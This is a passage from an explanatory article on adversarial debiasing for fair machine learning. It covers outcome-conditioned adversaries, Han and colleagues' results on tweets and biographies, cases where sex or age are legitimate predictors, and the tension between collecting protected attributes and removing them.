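He also acknowledges that some discrimination probably remains in his altered datasets, and that he did not analyse it. He left the effect on later analyses to another paper, so his experiments don't show how much accuracy a model loses when trained on the altered data, or which group its errors affect.

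### Adversaries that know the outcome

An employer who trusts its records can give the adversary the true outcome along with the altered record, as Zhang and colleagues did with a single model's predictions. The encoder's goal becomes independence among people with the same outcome:

P(Z = z | S = s, Y = y) = P(Z = z | Y = y).

If the encoder achieves this, every model that predicts Y from Z alone has equal error rates for women and men within each outcome.

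Zhao, Coston and colleagues train one adversary for successful people and another for unsuccessful ones in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019). They prove that this reduces the lower limit on the two groups' errors to zero, because a perfect prediction no longer breaks the rule. Selection rates may still differ, but by no more than the gap in recorded success rates, which is 40 points here.

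On Adult, their method reduced the gap between men's and women's overall error rates from about 12 percentage points to almost zero. It also made more errors in total, because it weighted both income classes equally although only a quarter of the people in Adult are high earners. On COMPAS, where the two outcomes are about equally common, it lost the least accuracy of the methods compared.

*Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2022) uses a single adversary with one layer that processes every representation and a separate layer for each outcome. The adversary adds the output of the shared layer to that of the layer for the person's true outcome, then predicts the protected attribute. It can therefore learn clues that apply to everyone as well as clues that apply only to people with a particular outcome, such as nurses.

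They tested it on the tweets in two dialects and on biographies labelled with 28 professions. The biographies had four protected groups, defined by the person's sex and the wealth of their country. For each method, they chose the fairest version that lost no more than 5% of accuracy on validation data. To calculate the gap, they added up how far each group's true positive rate was from the overall rate, then averaged these sums over the outcomes, giving more weight to larger sums.

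| Training | Tweets, accuracy | Tweets, gap | Biographies, accuracy | Biographies, gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No adversary | 72.3% | 38.8 | 81.5% | 44.5 |
| Ordinary adversary | 68.1% | 7.1 | 77.2% | 38.0 |
| Larger ordinary adversary | 72.5% | 8.0 | 77.9% | 37.9 |
| One adversary per outcome | 68.3% | 4.7 | 77.6% | 34.5 |
| Shared and outcome-specific layers | 70.3% | 4.8 | 77.6% | 36.3 |

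Both designs that separate the outcomes left smaller gaps than the ordinary adversaries, including the larger one, so size alone does not explain the difference. Adding the outcome to an ordinary adversary's input did not reliably reduce the gap, which rose to 40.1 on the biographies. Han and colleagues conclude that their design is better than separate adversaries, but the evidence is weak. Their design was more accurate on the tweets, while separate adversaries left a smaller gap on the biographies, and results varied by several points between runs. All methods left most of the gap on the biographies.

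These methods return representations for one task, and the representations can still reveal sex. Suppose a representation shows exactly who succeeded. Guessing that the successful people are men and the others are women is then right for 60% of the men and 80% of the women, a balanced accuracy of 70%. The employer therefore could not release such data as free of information about sex. The representation also would not provide any protection in a model for a different outcome.

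The approach also inherits any bias in the records. A model that reproduced the records exactly would make no errors in either group and would select 60% of the men and 20% of the women, even if the managers' prejudice had caused the whole difference.

### When the attribute is relevant

A protected attribute is sometimes a legitimate predictor. Age affects the risk of many diseases, so a diagnostic model that cannot use age information may miss something a doctor would consider. In Adeli and colleagues' brain scans, removing every sign of age could also have removed signs of HIV. They reduced this risk by training their adversary only on healthy people. This made it, in effect, an outcome-specific adversary for one outcome.

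Minatel, Parmezan and colleagues, in *Assessing the Role of Sensitive Attributes in Adversarial Debiasing*, give a similar example from criminal justice. Women are much less likely than men to reoffend. If risk scores have the same distribution for both sexes, they will overstate the risk for women, understate it for men, or both.

They also tested whether Zhang and colleagues' predictor should receive the protected attribute as an input. Across 23 datasets, leaving it out usually gave fairer and more accurate models, with an average F1 score of 0.89 compared with 0.81 when it was included. However, nine of the datasets come from one drug-use survey of 1,885 people, so those nine are not independent evidence.

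Results differed across the three medical datasets. For detecting irregular heartbeats, including sex improved both accuracy and fairness. For diabetes, leaving it out was fairer but slightly less accurate, and for heart disease the results were mixed. Before removing age or sex, a hospital should therefore compare models with and without that attribute on its own patients and check the error rates for each group.

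### Collecting the attribute in order to remove it

The adversary needed the attribute for training even when the predictor did not receive it. An employer that never asks applicants their sex cannot train an adversary to predict it or test whether an attacker could. Minatel and colleagues cite earlier work on the conflict between rules that restrict the collection of sensitive data and methods that need such data to prevent discrimination.

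The employer can keep the attribute in a separate file that only the people who train and test the encoder can open. Deleting the file after training would make it impossible to check later shortlists.

The adversary can be trained even if some people don't disclose their protected attributes. In Han and colleagues' study, only 28% of the biographies had labels for both sex and the wealth of the person's country, so they trained the main model on all the biographies and the adversary on the labelled ones. This made the balance of accuracy and fairness somewhat worse. The employer could do the same if some applicants leave the question blank, but the adversary would learn only from those who answered, so it could miss proxies that are common among those who did not.
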